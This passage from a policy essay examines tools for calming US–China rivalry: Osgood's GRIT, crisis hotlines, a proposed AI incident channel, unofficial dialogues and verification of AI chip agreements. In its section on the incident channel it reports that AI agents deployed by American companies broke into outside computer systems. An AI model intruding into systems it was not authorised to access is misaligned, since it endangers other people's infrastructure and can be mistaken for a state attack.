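More time doesn't help much if each side thinks the other is using it to prepare the next blow. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. A government that follows it does roughly this:

1. It announces publicly that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension.
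2. It describes each step in advance and carries it out on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return.
3. It chooses steps that the rival can check for itself.
4. It invites the rival to reciprocate but lets the rival decide how.
5. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing.
6. It keeps the means to defend itself, and if the rival takes advantage, it retaliates in proportion and no further.
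7. It takes bigger steps as the rival reciprocates.

A government caught in Jervis's spiral can dismiss one friendly act as weakness or a trick, but it has more trouble dismissing a series of friendly acts that its rival announced beforehand and carried out on time.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s with the prisoner's dilemma. Participants thought they were playing against another person, but their opponent was a fixed programme. In the GRIT condition, the programme announced that it would cooperate and then did so. Lindskold and Collins (1978) found that both groups and individuals cooperated more in response to this than to competitive play. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) reported that even people who had started out competitive responded to it. But the experiments did not reproduce public pressure on negotiators or the risk that the other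 side secretly intends to cheat, and the participants had very little at stake.

The best-known real case began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy said the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Khrushchev welcomed it and announced a halt in the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June and signed a treaty with Britain on 5 August banning all but underground tests. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

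The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called this "the Kennedy experiment", noted that both countries gave up little in the early steps. Both had just finished large series of nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union may have been phasing out the bombers anyway. The governments had also arranged the test-ban talks before Kennedy spoke, the Cuban crisis had frightened both of them, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. The speech probably helped, but the two sides were already looking for a way to get along.

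In later cases, the other side did not always match a unilateral step. In August 1985 Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing on his own for about a year and a half, but the US went on testing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), studied decades of recorded dealings between the US, the Soviet Union and China and found that the three powers often answered cooperation with cooperation.

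A small concession can be a reasonable bet, despite critics' objection that an ambitious rival will take it and give nothing in return. If a government loses 2 units when the rival ignores the concession and gains a net 6 when the rival reciprocates, the concession is worth making as long as the chance of reciprocation is above 25%. A government that gives up after three ignored concessions has lost 6 units. It would lose more to a patient rival that reciprocated the small concessions in order to obtain a large one.

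Osgood's remedy of keeping the means to retaliate works better for tariffs than for chips. Washington can reimpose a tariff, but it can't take back chips that a Chinese company has already received. A reversible concession on AI, such as suspending a rule for 90 days, therefore makes a better opening move.

The rival may also undervalue a concession because of who is offering it. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for cutting nuclear weapons. About 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the US when they heard that President Reagan had proposed it, but only 44% did when they heard it came from Gorbachev.

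China's extension of its minerals suspension on 24 November had some features of GRIT, since it was unilateral, easy to check and reversible. But Beijing did not present it as the first in a series of steps or say what kind of response it would welcome, so Washington could treat it as routine.

### Hotlines and unanswered calls

Each of these measures depends on whether the two governments can reach each other. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes poor communication as one of the glaring weaknesses that the Cuban crisis exposed. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took around twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The hotline set up in 1963 used teletype rather than telephone because a written message leaves less room for mistranslation and gives the reader time to think.

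War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists several uses of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Washington contacted Moscow over it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and President Barack Obama used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

A hotline can also carry threats, as Miller points out. On 10 June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn President Lyndon Johnson that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson moved warships closer to Syria. The crisis passed, but it is hard to prove that the hotline was the reason.

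Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a review for charitable donors, finds a clear theory of how hotlines should help but little data on whether they do. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) adds that institutions have promoted hotlines based on several competing ideas of what "communication" means. A link that transmits text perfectly may do nothing to make the reader believe it. Still, hotlines are so cheap that they would be worth having even if they prevented few disasters.

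The US and China already have hotlines, but Beijing has repeatedly not answered. Elmgren and Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate military link, which requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, as a Chinese balloon drifted over the US, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried for several hours to reach his Chinese counterparts, according to The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*.

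Not answering was a way of showing displeasure, so better equipment would not have fixed the problem. Beijing risked little by not answering because no Chinese city was in danger. An AI incident might be different if a runaway system threatened networks in both countries. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, similarly think the best protection against a government using the channel as a bargaining chip is for both governments to feel about equally at risk.

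### What the AI incident channel needs

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September still needs a definition of an incident. In 2026, American companies admitted that some of their AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

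Elmgren and Koh suggest defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Slow deterioration would not count. This definition would keep minor events out of the channel, but it may be too narrow. If an agent entered a Chinese power company's network and broke nothing, the intrusion might not qualify, although Beijing could easily mistake it for preparation for an attack. A better test might be whether the other side could reasonably read the event as deliberate.

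The proposal also sends incidents that clearly involve a hostile state to other channels and keeps arguments about blame out of this one. That makes sense for later discussions, but in the first hour neither government may know who was responsible, and the most useful thing either can say is that it did not order the incident.

The other side then has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose Chinese officials find the agent in the power company's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to claim an accident after 95% of accidents and 60% of attacks, so its claim lowers their estimated chance of an attack only from 50% to 39%. If Washington also sends the agent's activity logs and a way to shut it down, which they expect after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, their estimate falls to about 6%. A standard form should therefore include details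 that an attacker wouldn't want to give, such as where the system has been, whether it is still running and how to stop it.

Someone also has to be on duty day and night to read the form. Bessent and He can negotiate the arrangement, but other officials would have to staff it. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Washington and Moscow set these up under a 1987 agreement, and they pass on arms-control notices around the clock. Elmgren and Koh suggest a similar office in the State Department, with a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI companies' models. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Each office would need named deputies with authority to send a first factual message before consulting their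 leaders.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University prefers a military hotline for AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. He worries that one country's automated cyber defences could provoke the other's before any human understood what was happening. Soldiers would be the right people to call about that, but China has tended to suspend military contacts before other contacts, so a civilian channel is more likely to stay open when relations are bad. The US and China could have both, since they agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

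Authentication matters more than it did in 1963, because convincing fake messages and voices are now easy to make. War on the Rocks reports that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly led to war between the US and China in spring 2026. The original hotline encoded its messages with single-use tapes that each side delivered through its embassy. Governments could protect the AI channel in a similar way by exchanging codes in person and confirming urgent messages over a second link.

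The people operating a hotline need practice. Operators on the US–Soviet hotline sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature. The two sides of an AI hotline could rehearse a made-up incident every month and record how long a useful reply took. If one side began skipping the drills, the other would find out before a real incident.

The channel's biggest gap may be inside the US. Al-Sayed notes that private companies hold most of the facts about AI incidents, whereas a government reporting on its own nuclear weapons already has the facts, and that some recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. Unless the law requires companies to tell the government quickly, the US official on night duty could learn of an American incident from Beijing. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but they would start building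 the channel anyway because improving domestic reporting and building the channel will both take time.

An emergency channel also needs routine meetings to support it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks in which officials would agree on definitions, exchange information and review incidents. They model these talks on the two countries' long-running consultations on safety at sea. China cancelled those consultations after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, but they resumed in 2024. Talks on AI are unlikely to be much more durable than that.

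### Talks between people who can't sign anything

Experts and former officials can keep talking when governments won't. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It continued through a period of more than two years without official AI talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds that absence of official talks remarkable.

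In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), participant R. David Edelman says that such meetings let people try out ideas that governments can completely disown. Officials also rarely have a hundred hours to spend on one subject. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress is uneven, with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance.

The dialogue's most concrete product is a pair of glossaries of AI terms, one from each side, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily that comparing definitions showed where the two sides saw risks differently. The participants also stressed human control over nuclear decisions, a principle Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. The dialogue may have helped bring about that affirmation, but the idea was already common among officials and scholars.

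In September 2026 two participants published proposals ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the same phrase for different things. The Shenzhen pledge, made two months later, still allows this kind of ambiguity.

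Scientists have their own meetings. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a list of priorities for AI safety research in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. In July of that year, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and urged international cooperation against AI systems that don't do what people intend. A new edition of the Singapore list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has priorities that include assessing loss-of-control risk and secure facilities for testing models.

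Unofficial talks bind no one. People who think the talks are pointless, or whose governments won't let them travel, don't attend, so agreement among participants may be a poor guide to whether their governments would agree. But unofficial cooperation has produced more than statements. In 1986, while the US and Soviet governments argued about whether a nuclear test ban could be verified, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed American seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. AI researchers could similarly test an inspection method at one willing data centre in each country.

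### When negotiators change

Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance applies only while both leaders remain in office. Written records, an overlap between old and new negotiators and a shared draft can help a successor take over, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

A written record settles what negotiators' predecessors promised. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move an inch to the east if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. No treaty ruled out new members in eastern Europe, and Russian and Western officials have argued ever since about whether Baker made a promise. The unpublished understandings in the dispute over the November chip rule could lead to the same argument. But a written record can backfire, since some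 arrangements survive because neither government has to defend them in public, as with the American fishing boats off Peru. A confidential note that both sides initial may be the best compromise.

When an outgoing negotiator and a successor overlap, the successor can learn what the written record leaves out. In January 2025, Biden's envoy, Brett McGurk, and Trump's incoming envoy, Steve Witkoff, worked together on a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Mediators announced a deal five days before Trump took office. The inauguration also served as a deadline, so the overlap doesn't fully explain the deal, and Israel resumed its attacks in March before the parties had agreed on a second phase. An overlap works only if the outgoing government cooperates. If it doesn't, the next best option is to keep the same deputies and interpreters.

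With a shared draft, both sides edit one document instead of exchanging rival ones. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote a draft, took criticism from the Egyptians and Israelis separately, and revised it more than twenty times in thirteen days. A new negotiator can see from such a text which sentences are settled and which are still in dispute. The chair's "rolling text" has served this purpose in the CCW talks as delegates have changed.

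Even an agreed agenda would have helped the 2024 US–China talks. Hass calls them "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas about their purpose.

No procedure can stop a government from changing or abandoning a text it no longer wants. Baruch inherited a finished plan and rewrote the part that mattered most to Moscow, and President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although the text ran to more than a hundred pages.

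### Checking AI commitments

The commitment problem remains even if the two sides communicate reliably. Verification can ease it by revealing a violation while the other side can still respond.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds on a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It sets out six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. The layers include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A cheat has to defeat all six to go undetected. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would have about a 95% chance.

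The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of layers. If each layer raised a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one would do so in about 26% of inspections of an honest country. A treaty therefore needs a calm way to deal with unclear results. When the IAEA gets such results, it sometimes has its inspectors re-establish the whole inventory of nuclear material at a site, which is slow and expensive. Inspectors under an AI treaty could similarly recount the chips.

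Most of the technical layers of verification are not ready. Companies have not yet built many of the devices, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because access can often replace technology, for example when inspectors are allowed to walk through a data centre. The obstacle is then political, since each government would have to let its main rival into its most valuable facilities.

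In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris said he expects an AI disaster to push Trump and Xi towards an emergency halt. Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government, also said that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today.

| Commitment | Can a rival check it now? |
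|---|---|
| Not to build huge new data centres | Mostly, from satellite images and signs of power use |
| To keep a declared number of chips at a site | Yes, if the host admits inspectors |
| To test models before release | Partly, by reading the records and repeating tests on released models |
| Not to train models above an agreed size | Not with confidence, because a building full of chips looks much the same whatever it computes |
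| To keep humans involved in military decisions | Hardly at all, because a change of software leaves no outward trace |
| To have no secret project or better algorithm | No |

Two governments could also run the same tests honestly and disagree about whether a model had passed, because assessing loss-of-control risk is still a research problem, according to the 2026 Singapore list.

Inspectors also need to confirm a violation before the violator can build a decisive lead. An inspection system that takes three months to do so is good enough if the lead takes two years to build, but useless if the lead takes two weeks. Chips and data centres are therefore the best things to limit first, because they take months or years to produce and a rival can count them. Limiting them would not rule out a sudden gain from better algorithms, but it could slow the shift in power, and in Powell's model bargainers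 can cope with a slow shift.

### Matching the measure to the problem

A measure that suits one problem can make another worse, so the choice depends on what is driving the escalation.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extension or stopped clock | Time pressure | One side is gaining strength, or repeated extensions have made the date meaningless |
| Interim deal | Time pressure, and shifting power if it freezes the source of the shift | It leaves out the activity that matters |
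| GRIT | Lost trust | The rival pockets the concessions, or distrusts them because of who offers them |
| Hotline or AI incident channel | Misperception | Nobody answers, nobody believes the message, or the company with the facts hasn't reported them |
| Unofficial dialogue | Misperception and, slowly, lost trust | Governments ignore it |
| Records, overlap and a shared draft | Misperception and lost trust after a change of negotiator | The new government wants a different deal |
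| Verification | Shifting power and lost trust | The violation is invisible, or detection comes too late |
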